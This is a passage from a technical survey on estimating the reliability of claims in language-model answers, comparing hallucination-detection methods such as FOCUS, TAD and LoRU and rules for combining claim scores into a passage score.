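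The comparison leaves out true claims, though. A detector works if false claims have higher entropy than true ones. If entropy falls for all claims as the subject becomes clearer, the detector could separate true from false just as well later in an answer. Most follow-on claims also come from answers with long runs of errors, which may differ from other answers in ways unrelated to the first error. A better test would compare true and false claims at the same position, once after a true claim and once after a false one.

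Chakrabarti argues that methods based only on the model's own probabilities inherently cannot detect follow-on errors. After an error, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities halves in less than one token, while its disagreement with a larger, stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve. Calculating this disagreement requires the stronger model's probabilities. But the smaller model's uncertainty could still correlate with the disagreement well enough to help detect these errors, and the experiment did not measure how well semantic entropy detects them.

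Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, compared unsupported tokens with supported ones. Annotators had marked every unsupported stretch of text in answers from three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, all since replaced by newer models. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities distinguished the first token of an unsupported stretch from supported tokens with an AUROC of almost 0.8. For later tokens in the same stretch, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

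One would expect this if token probabilities are conditional on earlier errors. However, a typical stretch was only six to eight tokens long, so many of the later tokens probably completed a name or phrase. Once a model has written "Univers", the next few letters are easy to predict whether or not Orrell attended a university. The result is a good reason not to average token probabilities over a whole claim, since one uncertain token may provide most of the evidence that the claim is wrong. We learn less from it about whether an error in one claim hides an error in the next.

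### Passing doubt along attention links

One way to correct for inherited errors is to make a token's score worse if it depends on uncertain earlier tokens. *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind called FOCUS. It uses the model's attention weights, which are numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one.

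The calculation is easiest to follow in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.focus*, which is part of an open-source library of uncertainty methods. Each token i first gets a score u_i for its own uncertainty. This score combines how improbable the token was with how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives, after an adjustment that gives more weight to rare tokens. If the token belongs to a keyword, such as a name, date, number or noun, the program then adds part of the scores of earlier tokens:

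h_i = u_i + γ Σ_{j<i} w_ij h_j.

Here w_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, scaled so that each keyword's weights add up to 1, and γ controls how much uncertainty passes from earlier tokens. Suppose "1903" has a score of 4.0, and "moss" has an uncertainty of 1.2 on its own, with half its attention weight on "1903". With γ = 0.8, the score for "moss" rises to 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.8, plus any contribution from other earlier tokens. The score for the whole text is the average over its keywords.

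Like the law of total probability, FOCUS carries doubt about one statement over to the statements that depend on it. But its scores are not probabilities, and it uses attention to identify dependence, which is a rough guide at best. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that Gemma 7B gave the most attention to the immediately preceding token in 76% of cases. That token often belongs to the same phrase, while the claim that a sentence depends on may be much further back.

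Tests of FOCUS give mixed results. *HalluEntity* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in single names and other entities, found that the method improved when it passed uncertainty along from earlier text and when it restricted attention to certain types of word. But the five uncertainty-based methods in the benchmark had trouble locating errors and flagged too much correct content. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) includes a comparison over twelve tasks in which FOCUS averaged 0.392 and perplexity averaged 0.385. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability per token and passes no uncertainty along.

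### Learning the correction from data

Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the fixed rule in FOCUS with one that a program learns from examples. Their method, trainable attention-based dependency (TAD), applies the law of total probability to each token and the one before it. If a_i is the probability that the language model gave to token i, and m_i is the corrected probability, then

m_i = a_i m_{i−1} + G_i (1 − m_{i−1}).

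The unknown quantity is G_i, the probability that token i is correct if the previous token was wrong. A small regression model estimates it from a_i, from the corrected probability m_{i−1} of the previous token, and from the attention weights between the two tokens in every layer of the language model. The program computes the corrected probabilities from left to right, using each one to compute the next. Averaging these probabilities usually gives the best score for long answers, while adding up their logarithms works slightly better for short ones.

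To train the regression, the researchers needed a value of G_i for each token in a set of example answers. They rearranged the formula:

G_i = (m_i − a_i m_{i−1}) / (1 − m_{i−1}).

They then replaced m_i and m_{i−1} with labels from a reference answer. In the simple version, a token's label is 1 if it appears anywhere in the reference and 0 if it doesn't. In the adjusted version, the label also depends on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether two texts agree in meaning. The label is (1 + s)/2 if the token appears in the reference and s if it doesn't, where s is the AlignScore of the whole answer.

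The training values are not always probabilities. With the simple labels, the formula divides by zero whenever the previous token has label 1, so a program has to skip such tokens or adjust their labels. With the adjusted labels, the value can be negative. Suppose s is 0.2, the previous token appears in the reference, and the current token doesn't but has a probability of 0.95. Then G_i = (0.2 − 0.95 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = −0.925. A value like this corrects for the language model's overconfidence as well as for dependence on the previous token, so better results from TAD could come from either correction.

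Another regression, trained to predict the marginal probability directly without the formula that links each token to the previous one, performed worse than TAD, which suggests that the dependence matters. However, its results also showed that attention weights alone contain much of the information about whether a token is correct.

The main experiments used nine datasets and three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how quickly the quality of the remaining answers rises when rejecting the most uncertain answers first. A perfect order scores 1, a random order scores 0, and a worse than random order scores below 0. Some of the results for Gemma 7B are below. Quality is word overlap with a reference for the first two datasets and accuracy for the others.

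| Dataset | Sequence probability | Perplexity | FOCUS | TAD, simple labels | TAD, adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| PubMedQA (long medical answers) | −0.46 | 0.53 | −0.36 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| SciQ (short science answers) | 0.81 | −0.32 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

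Across all the datasets, TAD with adjusted labels had the best average rank of 16 methods for each of the three models. It adds about 0.1% to the time needed to write an answer, while methods that sample several answers add 340% to 460%. It helped most with summaries. For trivia, multiplying the token probabilities worked better than TAD, probably because a short answer contains few earlier tokens that could skew the model's probabilities.

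The comparison favours TAD, however, because it was trained on reference answers from the same dataset and the other methods had no such training. When the researchers trained it on the other datasets instead, its PRR for summaries by Llama 3 8B fell from 0.58 to 0.21 with adjusted labels, and from 0.36 to 0.01 with simple ones. For long medical answers, the PRR with simple labels fell less, from 0.43 to 0.26. Much of what TAD learns is therefore specific to a type of text. The tests measured only how well TAD ranks whole answers, not whether its corrected probabilities are calibrated.

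Looking back only one token also limits how much doubt about one claim can affect later ones. If a_i is 0.95 and G_i is 0.20 at every step, each step passes on three-quarters of any change in the previous token's corrected probability. After ten tokens, less than 6% of the change is left. Doubt about the claim that Orrell was a botanist would barely affect the score of a claim about her moss two sentences later, even though the second claim depends on the first.

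The 2025 version of *Unconditional Truthfulness* uses uncertainty scores from earlier tokens as inputs and trains the regression in two stages. Training in two stages presumably helps because, when the program judges a new answer, those scores are its own estimates rather than labels from a reference. Vazhentsev and colleagues report substantial improvements over other trained methods and untrained ones on ten datasets. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) found that attention to the previous two to five tokens worked best, but its detector is a small transformer that can combine these local patterns across the whole text. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) starts from the final answer to a problem and follows attention links back through the reasoning to find the tokens that matter most. It can therefore reach more distant steps, although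 it still relies on attention to identify what the answer depends on.

### Comparing a token with its neighbours

*LoRU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's uncertainty with that of the tokens just before it. To study how uncertainty depends on context, the researchers first had Qwen3.6-27B answer 100 research questions in explicit steps. They measured each step's uncertainty as the average negative log-probability of its tokens, once with the question and earlier steps in the input and once without them.

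A step's in-context uncertainty had a correlation of 0.456 with that of the step before it. When the researchers used the earlier step's isolated uncertainty instead, the correlation fell to 0.048. The low figure mainly shows that scores in context and in isolation measure different things. An isolated score is computed without even the question, so it probably reflects how predictable the step's wording is. The drop does not show that neighbouring steps are linked only through context, because their isolated scores also correlated with each other, at 0.656.

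Some questions make a model uncertain throughout its answer, which explains part of the 0.456 correlation between neighbouring steps. Subtracting each answer's average uncertainty reduced the correlation to 0.171. The subtraction itself lowers the correlation, and in answers of nine or ten steps it would give even unrelated scores a correlation of about −0.12. Some dependence between neighbours therefore remains, but it fades with distance. Before the subtraction, the correlation fell to 0.283 for steps six places apart. After the subtraction, it was indistinguishable from zero for steps three or more places apart. Between single tokens, most of the dependence disappeared within a few positions.

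In a second experiment, the researchers used two-part questions, such as who wrote a book and where that person was born. Llama 3.1 8B was given a correct or incorrect answer to the first part and then answered the second. The researchers calculated the probability of that second answer twice, once in context and once under a separate prompt that asked the second question directly, with the first answer filled in. The second answer was more probable in context in 63.7% of 1,042 cases, and on average context raised the typical token probability by about 35%.

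The increase did not differ reliably between correct first answers and clearly wrong ones, so context seems to make the model more confident whether or not that context is true. But the design may exaggerate the effect. The model wrote the second answer in context, and an answer that a model chooses under one prompt tends to be more probable under that prompt than under another. Also scoring answers that the model wrote under the separate prompt would show how much of the increase comes from this selection.

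Since the same uncertainty can mean different things in different contexts, LoRU (short for Local Relative Uncertainty) ranks each token against the 20 tokens before it. The rank is the share of those tokens that were less uncertain, with ties counting half. A token with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a rank of 1 if the previous 20 were all at 0.1, and a rank of 0 if they were all at 0.8. The ranks only determine which tokens count towards the final score, which is calculated from the original uncertainties in one of three ways:

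- ScanTop finds the five consecutive tokens with the highest average rank and averages their uncertainties.
- PartitionTop divides the answer into blocks of 20 tokens, takes the highest-ranked token from each block and averages the uncertainties of these tokens.
- WeightedAgg keeps all the tokens but gives more weight to sentences with high average ranks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested these variants on three models, with mathematics and factual questions and five existing scores. The best variant, chosen separately for each setting, improved the AUROC for detecting wrong final answers in 76.9% of 65 settings, with an average relative gain of 5.5%. Choosing the variant this way inflates the 76.9% figure. If two independent variants each had an even chance of beating the original score, at least one would do so 75% of the time. The LoRU variants are not independent, so chance would produce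 a lower figure, but the result is still weak evidence that any one of them works.

The evidence for PartitionTop is stronger on MuSiQue, a set of factual questions that require four steps, where it improved the score in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the improved scores were often still poor. For Qwen3.8-27B, one rose from an AUROC of 0.377 to 0.401, which is still worse than guessing. ScanTop raised the same score to 0.546, but for a smaller Qwen model it lowered the AUROC on one set of mathematics problems from 0.871 to 0.357. LoRU also cannot detect an error if the model is equally confident in every token around it, as can happen when a model elaborates on an earlier mistake.

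### Scoring a claim on its own

A more direct way to remove the influence of earlier text is to give the model one claim in a new conversation and ask for the probability that it is true. This is meant to estimate the claim's marginal probability, whereas a token probability from the original passage measures how well the claim fits the text before it. The difference mattered in the snowballing experiment, where GPT-4 rejected most of its own false justifications when given them separately. The drawback is that it takes longer. Vazhentsev and colleagues estimate that running the model again over its answer roughly doubles the time needed.

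An earlier error can still affect a claim's score when the passage is left out, because the claim can contain an earlier one as a premise. Claim 8, for example, assumes that the moss was discovered. A model that treats the discovery as given and scores only the name might give this claim 0.9 in a new conversation, even if it gives the discovery 0.7. The 0.9 is then a probability conditional on the discovery, and multiplying it by 0.7 gives a marginal probability of 0.63. The separate prompt in the LoRU experiment had the same limitation, because it included the first answer even when that answer was wrong.

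Scoring a claim in isolation can also remove useful evidence. If a biography correctly identifies Orrell as a Welsh botanist, that helps the model distinguish her from other people called Orrell. Without this information, the score may be too low or apply to the wrong person. Adding the identifying details to the claim solves this problem but adds premises that may be false.

Sampling new biographies avoids some of these difficulties. Some will mention the Greenland expedition and others won't, so the share that supports claim 7 averages over different versions of the earlier text. That share is close to the marginal probability only if the model includes the expedition about as often as the expedition is likely to have happened. A true claim gets a low score if most biographies discuss something else. If the program instead samples new continuations of the original biography, they all start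 from the same earlier claims, so the score is again conditional on those claims.

A program could also score each claim with and without the earlier text and flag those that look much more certain with it, since an earlier error may be making them look reliable. The LoRU experiment gives little reason to expect this to work, because context raised confidence about as much after correct first answers as after wrong ones. A large gap between the two scores shows that the score depends on the earlier text, but someone still has to check whether that text is true.

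## Averages, products and minimums compared

Researchers have used at least six rules to turn claim scores into a passage score. In the table, p_(1) is the lowest score in the passage, p_(2) the second lowest, and so on.

| Rule | Formula | Score for the Orrell biography |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p_1 + … + p_n) / n | 0.80 |
| Product | p_1 × … × p_n | 0.098 |
| Geometric mean | (p_1 × … × p_n)^(1/n) | 0.79 |
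| Minimum | p_(1) | 0.60 |
| Rank-weighted mean | Σ w_r p_(r), with w_r = 2(n − r + 1) / (n(n + 1)) | 0.75 |
| Filtered mean | mean of the scores above a threshold τ | 0.86 |

The weights in a rank-weighted mean are a choice. Here, the lowest of ten scores gets ten times the weight of the highest. The filtered mean uses a threshold of 0.75, which removes claims 5, 7 and 8.

### What each rule estimates

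If the scores are calibrated, their mean estimates the expected share of true claims, regardless of how the claims depend on each other. Errors in individual scores don't affect this estimate as long as the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

The product of the scores estimates the probability that every claim is true if the scores are calibrated and the claims are independent. It magnifies small calibration errors. If ten claims each have a 0.85 probability of being true but a score of 0.90, the mean is too high by 0.05, while the product is 0.35 instead of 0.20.

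The geometric mean is the score that would give the same product if every claim had it. It doesn't estimate any of the usual targets. It is never above the arithmetic mean, and for similar scores the gap is roughly their variance divided by twice the mean, or 0.007 for the Orrell biography. A single score near zero makes the gap much larger. If claim 8 had a score of 0.001 instead of 0.60, the arithmetic mean would fall to 0.74 and the geometric mean to 0.42. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) shows how this sensitivity can affect a method that scores an answer by its pair of neighbouring words with the lowest average confidence. Using the geometric instead of the arithmetic mean within pairs lowered the AUROC for detecting faulty answers by about 20 points on one benchmark.

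The minimum is an upper limit on the all-true probability, and the two are equal only if all the other claims are true whenever the weakest one is. The minimum also doesn't reflect how many claims are weak. A passage with one claim at 0.60 and nine at 0.99 gets the same score as a passage with ten claims at 0.60. If the claims are independent, the all-true probability is 0.55 for the first passage and 0.006 for the second.

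A rank-weighted mean lies between the mean and the minimum and doesn't estimate any particular quantity. Someone with labelled passages could choose weights that predict a particular quantity well, but those weights might not work for other kinds of passage.

The filtered mean estimates the expected share of true claims among those left after low-scoring claims are removed. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of filtering to write better answers. Its method collects claims from several answers to the same question, keeps those with low uncertainty and has a language model write a new answer from them. Bouchard and colleagues found that removing the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of supported claims from 72% to about 90%.

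The filtered mean, which averages only the claims that pass a threshold, is too high as a score for the original passage. It can never fall below the threshold, so a passage with nine claims at 0.20 and one at 0.90 would get 0.90 if only the last claim passed. It can also be too high for the shortened passage, which keeps only the claims that pass. If a scorer makes random errors, those claims include more overestimates than underestimates, even if the errors cancel out over all claims.

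### Longer passages, split claims and repeated claims

Three changes to the Orrell biography show how the rules are affected by length and by how a program splits the text. The first doubles the passage by adding ten claims with the same scores. The second splits claim 6 into "Orrell joined an expedition to Greenland", with a score of 0.90, and "Orrell joined an expedition to Greenland in 1903", with the original 0.80. The third lists claim 8 twice.

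| Rule | Original | Twice as long | Claim 6 split | Claim 8 repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Product | 0.098 | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.059 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rank-weighted mean | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Filtered mean | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A score for the all-true probability should fall as a passage gets longer, but the product falls too fast if claims share a cause. In the earlier beta-binomial example, doubling the passage to 20 claims lowers the all-true probability by a fifth and the product by about two-thirds. With enough factors, the product becomes uninformative. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that multiplying the confidences of individual tokens gave every long answer a score near zero, whether or not it was correct.

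The minimum stays the same here only because the added claims have the same scores as the old ones. In practice, a longer passage has more chances to include a very low score. If each claim has a one in ten chance of scoring below 0.5, independently of the others, the minimum is below 0.5 in 65% of passages with 10 claims and 88% of passages with 20.

Splitting or repeating a claim leaves the all-true probability unchanged but lowers the product, because the product then includes the same doubt twice. After the split, the product would have stayed at 0.098 if the second claim had covered only the date and been scored 0.89 given that the expedition happened, since 0.90 × 0.89 is about 0.80.

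Overlapping claims are common in practice. Bouchard and colleagues use a model to split passages into claims, and their instructions to it include a sample sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. The sample solution has eight claims, including that Collins was the Command Module Pilot, that he held this post on Apollo 11, and that he held it on Apollo 11 in 1969. The last of these entails the other two, so a product of the confidences would count the doubt about his post three times.

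Splitting or repeating a claim changes the mean because it changes the share of true claims, which the mean estimates. This also makes the mean easy to inflate. Adding ten obvious claims, each with a confidence of 0.95, would raise the biography's mean from 0.80 to 0.88 without making any of the original claims more reliable.

### How LUQ uses the mean

LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification), a method by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, averages twice. A program samples several answers to the same question and splits one of them into sentences. For each sentence i and each other answer j, a smaller model estimates the probability p_e that the answer supports the sentence and the probability p_c that it contradicts it. The score for the pair is

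e_ij = p_e / (p_e + p_c),

which leaves out the probability that the answer does neither. With n sentences and m other answers, the confidence in the passage is

C = (1/m) Σ_j (1/n) Σ_i e_ij.

LUQ gives each sentence equal weight, however many facts it contains. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared LUQ's uncertainty with FActScore, the share of claims that are supported, for biographies written by six models, all since replaced. The correlation ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini Pro, so biographies with higher uncertainty usually had lower FActScores.

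### Why the mean won

Bouchard and colleagues made the broadest comparison of combining rules for factual text. They gave 500 requests for biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains to five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. For each question, they sampled ten more answers and used them to score the claims in the original answer. They then measured the correlation between the passage score and the share of supported claims.

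When claim scores were averaged, the best scorer for each model had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 on biographies. On science and geography, the range was 0.37 to 0.62, although the 0.62 came from a method that scores whole answers. The geometric and rank-weighted means beat the ordinary mean in about a fifth of the combinations of model and scorer, but the ordinary mean was best overall. The minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The comparison did not include the product.

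Bouchard and colleagues conclude that isolated weak claims are poor indicators of how factual a response is overall. But their test favoured the mean, because its target, the share of supported claims, is itself a mean of labels that are 1 or 0. The function of the claim scores that correlates best with any target is the target's expected value given those scores. If each score is the correct probability that its claim is supported, given all the scores in the passage, the expected share is exactly the mean score, so no other rule could correlate better with the target. Real scores are less accurate, so other rules may sometimes do better.

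The results for the other rules fit this explanation. The geometric and rank-weighted means stay close to the ordinary mean when scores are similar. The minimum uses only one of the roughly 24 scores in a typical biography.

The ranking could reverse if the target were the probability that every claim is true. Suppose one passage has ten claims at 0.90, and another has nine at 0.99 and one at 0.19. The mean is slightly higher for the passage with the weak claim, 0.91 compared with 0.90. But that passage is free of errors at most 19% of the time, compared with 35% for the other if its claims are independent. Both the product and the minimum rank the two passages correctly.

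### A fair test for error-free passages

To compare the rules, researchers would label a passage 1 if all its claims are true and 0 otherwise, then apply every rule to the same claim scores. They would need to measure calibration and ranking separately. A mean of 0.80 is not meant as an 80% chance that the passage has no errors, so a comparison of ranking should not penalize the mean for its scale. To measure calibration, they could test the raw scores and also use other labelled passages to convert each rule's scores to probabilities. They should also compare passages of similar length, because counting claims alone would identify some of the faulty ones.

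The biographies in the study would be poorly suited to such a test. GPT-4o's contained about 24 claims each, and 79% of the claims were supported. If claims were independent, fewer than two of its 500 biographies would be free of errors. Clustering of errors would raise that number, but shorter passages or more accurate models would provide more error-free examples. The labels would also need to be more reliable. A second grading model matched the original grader's labels on 89% to 92% of claims, in samples split evenly between claims the original had marked supported and unsupported. At 92% agreement, if disagreements were independent, the two would give identical labels to every claim in only 14% of 24-claim passages.

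Bouchard and colleagues also graded whole sentences, which allows a rough check on the product. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies had about 4.9 claims per sentence, and 72% of the claims were supported. If claims were independent, about 20% of sentences would be fully supported, but the grader marked 46% as supported. For all five models, the share marked as supported was 1.5 to 2.5 times the predicted share. Overlapping claims and shared causes would tend to produce a gap in this direction, but they are not the only possible reasons for it. Sentences vary in length, the claim figures leave out subjective claims, and a grader might accept a sentence despite one faulty detail.

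The closest existing test of the rules concerns agents, not factual passages. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether an agent has completed a task, such as fixing a bug. A language model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as that the bug is gone and that the change caused no new defects. Each smaller claim is necessary for success, and together they are sufficient. The model attaches evidence from the agent's run to each one, scores them in separate calls, and multiplies the scores. Since success requires every smaller claim to be true, the target is an all-true probability.

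King and colleagues compared the product with the arithmetic and geometric means, the maximum and the Fréchet bounds (the upper bound is the minimum). Among the rules that need no training, the product was the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.10 on 495 agent runs. The error was 0.35 when the model was given the same claims and evidence but produced a single score for the whole task.

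This supports using the product as a practical rule, but it is only weak evidence that the claims are independent. Models asked directly about success were far too confident, and multiplying several numbers below 1 always lowers the result. Inflated claim scores make the product too high and positive dependence makes it too low, so the two errors can cancel. King and colleagues found violations of their independence assumption, but their method still worked. They also report that its advantage remained after a standard correction for overconfidence, so lower scores alone probably don't explain it.

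*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how such cancellation can arise in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to attach a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution, but rewarded it only for how well the combined score matched the correctness of the final answer. If a wrong solution has ten steps, each with a confidence of 0.80, the product is 0.11, which looks well calibrated even though the individual scores may be much too high. If the combined score is the minimum instead, at least one step must have a confidence of 0.11 to give the same result, so the reward encourages the model to identify the weak step.

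The results on 100 difficult problems fit this account. The calibration error is a smoothed version of the usual one.

| Rule used in training | Calibration error, whole solution | Calibration error, single steps | AUROC, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.166 | 0.311 | 0.741 |
| Minimum | 0.220 | 0.258 | 0.788 |

A passage score can therefore be fairly well calibrated even when the claim scores used to compute it are not. Someone who wants to rely on the passage score and also use the claim scores to decide which claims to check would have to test the two kinds of score separately.

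The right rule for combining scores also depends on what each score estimates. Process reward models score each step of a solution to help choose the best of several attempts. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the product and minimum work well when a score estimates whether that step is correct. The last score worked better for models that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from that step, because it already reflects the earlier steps and multiplying would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports a similar pattern.

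The choice of rule may matter less when scores are used only for ranking. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for choosing among eight solutions to visual reasoning problems. The geometric mean was best or close to best, but two simpler rules, the share of correct steps and the position of the first error, gave broadly similar results. For passages with the same number of claims, the product and geometric mean always give the same ranking.

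### Scoring the passage directly

A program can also score the whole passage without splitting it into claims. Bouchard and colleagues tested five such methods. Four compare the original answer with the ten resampled ones, using similarity of wording or meaning, the absence of contradictions, or the semantic entropy of the answers. The fifth takes the geometric mean of the original answer's token probabilities. For both averaged claim scores and whole-answer methods, the table gives the best correlation with the share of supported claims.

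| Model | Biographies, claims | Biographies, whole answer | Science and geography, claims | Science and geography, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Averaged claim scores did better than whole-answer methods in nine of the ten cases. The comparison favours them somewhat, because each case sets the best of 13 claim scorers against the best of at most five whole-answer methods. No single whole-answer method was reliable. BERTScore, which compares wording using a language model's representations of words, had correlations of 0.54 to 0.67 on biographies but −0.22 to 0.21 on the other questions. Token probabilities were useful for the two GPT models but almost useless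 for the Gemini models.

Whole-answer methods need much less computation. Comparing one answer with ten others takes ten comparisons, while checking each of its claims against each of the ten takes about 250, plus a call to a language model to split the answer into claims. Whole-answer methods also don't depend on how the answer is split. Their main practical drawback is that they can't show a reader which claims to doubt.

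Direct scoring has an advantage in principle for estimating the all-true probability, because a model trained or calibrated on labels for whole passages can learn how often they are free of errors without assuming anything about dependence. In the mathematics experiment by Wu and colleagues, training the model to give one confidence for the whole solution worked about as well as training it on the product. The calibration error was 0.177 for the single confidence and 0.166 for the product, and the AUROCs were 0.902 and 0.883, respectively.

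Without such training, asking a model directly can give a very inflated score. When King and colleagues asked Qwen-3.8 27B whether an agent had succeeded, the calibration error of its answers was 0.18 to 0.49 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 for the product of claim scores. Multiplying claim scores mainly improved calibration, as the direct answers ranked the agents' runs better on one benchmark, about as well on another and slightly worse on the third.

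### Does confidence in the parts match confidence in the whole?

If claim scores and a direct score came from one coherent set of beliefs, the chain rule would link them. For example, a model that gives claims 6 and 7 of the Orrell biography scores of 0.80 and 0.70 should give the two together a probability of 0.70, because claim 7 can't be true unless claim 6 is.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested this with two-step questions from MuSiQue, such as where the author of a certain book was born. They multiplied a model's confidence in the correct answer to the first step by its confidence in its answer to the second step when told the correct first answer. They then compared this product with the model's confidence in its answer to the full question. They argue that the two would be equal if the model's beliefs were coherent.

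The main experiment used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and measured confidence in three ways. The average gap was 0.257 when confidence was the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, and 0.268 when it was the probability of the word "True" after a question about whether the answer was correct. A gap of 0.257 would put the probability that claims 6 and 7 are both true at about 0.44 or 0.96. The higher value is impossible because claim 6 alone has a probability of 0.80.

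When the model stated its confidence as a number, the gap was only 0.060. Matta and colleagues attribute this to the model giving nearly everything a score close to 1, since 1 × 1 is 1 whether or not the answers are right. Such a model can pass the test even if it is badly calibrated. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the gap for five other models ranged from 0.244 to 0.320. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its gap from 0.244 to 0.144.

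Some of the gap comes from sampling noise. Suppose the true confidence is 0.5 in the full answer and about 0.71 in each of two steps. Even for a coherent model, the full-answer estimate and the product of the step estimates would differ by about 0.13 on average if each estimate came from 16 answers. The noise is smaller for confidences near 0 or 1.

A more serious problem is that coherent beliefs don't always satisfy the equation. Suppose a model has confidence 0.5 in each of two novelists as the author of a book, and confidence 1 that both were born in Ireland. Its confidence that the book's author was born in Ireland is then 1. But its confidence in the correct novelist is 0.5 and its confidence in Ireland given that novelist is 1, so the product is 0.5 and the test records a gap of 0.5. The gap arises because the product is the probability that both steps are right, while agreement among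 final answers also counts answers reached through the wrong novelist.

The same problem affects another result. On 31% of the questions, the model was more confident in its answer to the full question than in its answer to the second step when given the correct first answer. Matta and colleagues treat this as a violation of the laws of probability, because the second step alone should be easier, but it need not be one. A model that wrongly attributes a book to a famous novelist may be sure where that novelist was born and much less sure where the obscure person who really wrote it was born.

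A better test would be to ask for the probability that both steps are right, for example that a named person wrote the book and was born in Ireland. The next questions would be how probable the authorship is alone, and how probable the birthplace is assuming the authorship is right. All three probabilities would concern the same two claims, so the chain rule would have to hold.

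## Modelling which claims fail together

Researchers can use passages with labelled claims to estimate how the claims depend on each other, rather than assuming they are independent. Some statistical models give each passage its own level of reliability, some let reliability change from claim to claim, and some link particular statements in a graph. These models need different data, and not all of them are used to estimate the probability that every claim in a passage is true.

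### One level of reliability per passage

A random-intercept model represents a shared cause, such as an obscure subject, with one unobserved number per passage. For claim i in passage j, with score p_ij and label z_ij,

logit P(z_ij = 1 | u_j) = a + b × logit(p_ij) + u_j,

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and u_j is the passage's own level, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The constants a and b correct miscalibrated scores, and σ measures how much passages differ beyond what their scores predict. If the scores already reflect how well the language model knows each subject, σ will be small.

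Fitting the model requires many passages with several labelled claims each. For each passage, a program calculates the probability of the observed labels at every possible level u and averages the results over the normal distribution. It then chooses the a, b and σ that maximize the product of these averages over all passages. For a new passage, the program multiplies the claims' probabilities at each level and averages the products to get the probability that all the claims are true.

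The beta-binomial model can be fitted from just the number of true claims in each passage, because it gives all claims in a passage the same probability of being true. Suppose each passage has ten claims, and the share that are true has a mean of 0.90 and a variance of 0.0252 across passages. If the claims were independent, the variance would be 0.9 × 0.1/10 = 0.009, so the observed variance is 2.8 times as large. Setting the design effect, 1 + 9c, equal to 2.8 gives a correlation c of 0.2.

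Adding a random intercept changes what the other numbers in the formula mean. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to the errors of five language models on separate prompts and found a standard deviation of 2.8 between prompts on the logit scale. If passages differed this much, a claim with probability 0.90 in a typical passage would have probability 0.99 in a passage one standard deviation better and 0.35 in a passage one standard deviation worse. Over all passages, such claims would be true about three-quarters of the time. A program that inserts marginal probabilities into the formula without refitting *a* would therefore get the averages wrong.

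A Gaussian copula avoids this problem by separating the marginal probabilities from the dependence. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses one for errors that different language models make on the same question. Applied to claims, the formula would be

P(z_i = 1 | U) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p_i) + √r U) / √(1 − r)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, U is the passage's level and r controls the dependence. Averaging over U always gives back p_i. With r = 0.3, two claims that each have probability 0.8 have a correlation of 0.16 between their labels. The all-true probability for the Orrell biography is then 0.25, compared with 0.10 from the product rule. Even this mild dependence raises it about as much as the biography's logical relations did on their own.

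The value of r has to come from other passages, because a single passage has only one accuracy level and can't show how much levels vary. Even that one level can be estimated only roughly from the passage's claims. For example, a passage with an accuracy of 0.80 will have ten true claims out of ten 11% of the time. In the beta-binomial model with mean 0.9 and correlation 0.2, finding that eight of ten claims are true lowers the passage's estimated accuracy from 0.90 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

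Checking a few claims can still help. If an editor checks three of the ten claims and finds them all true, the probability that the other seven are all true rises from 0.63 to 0.74 in this model. If the claims were independent, it would stay at 0.48.

### Reliability that changes along the passage

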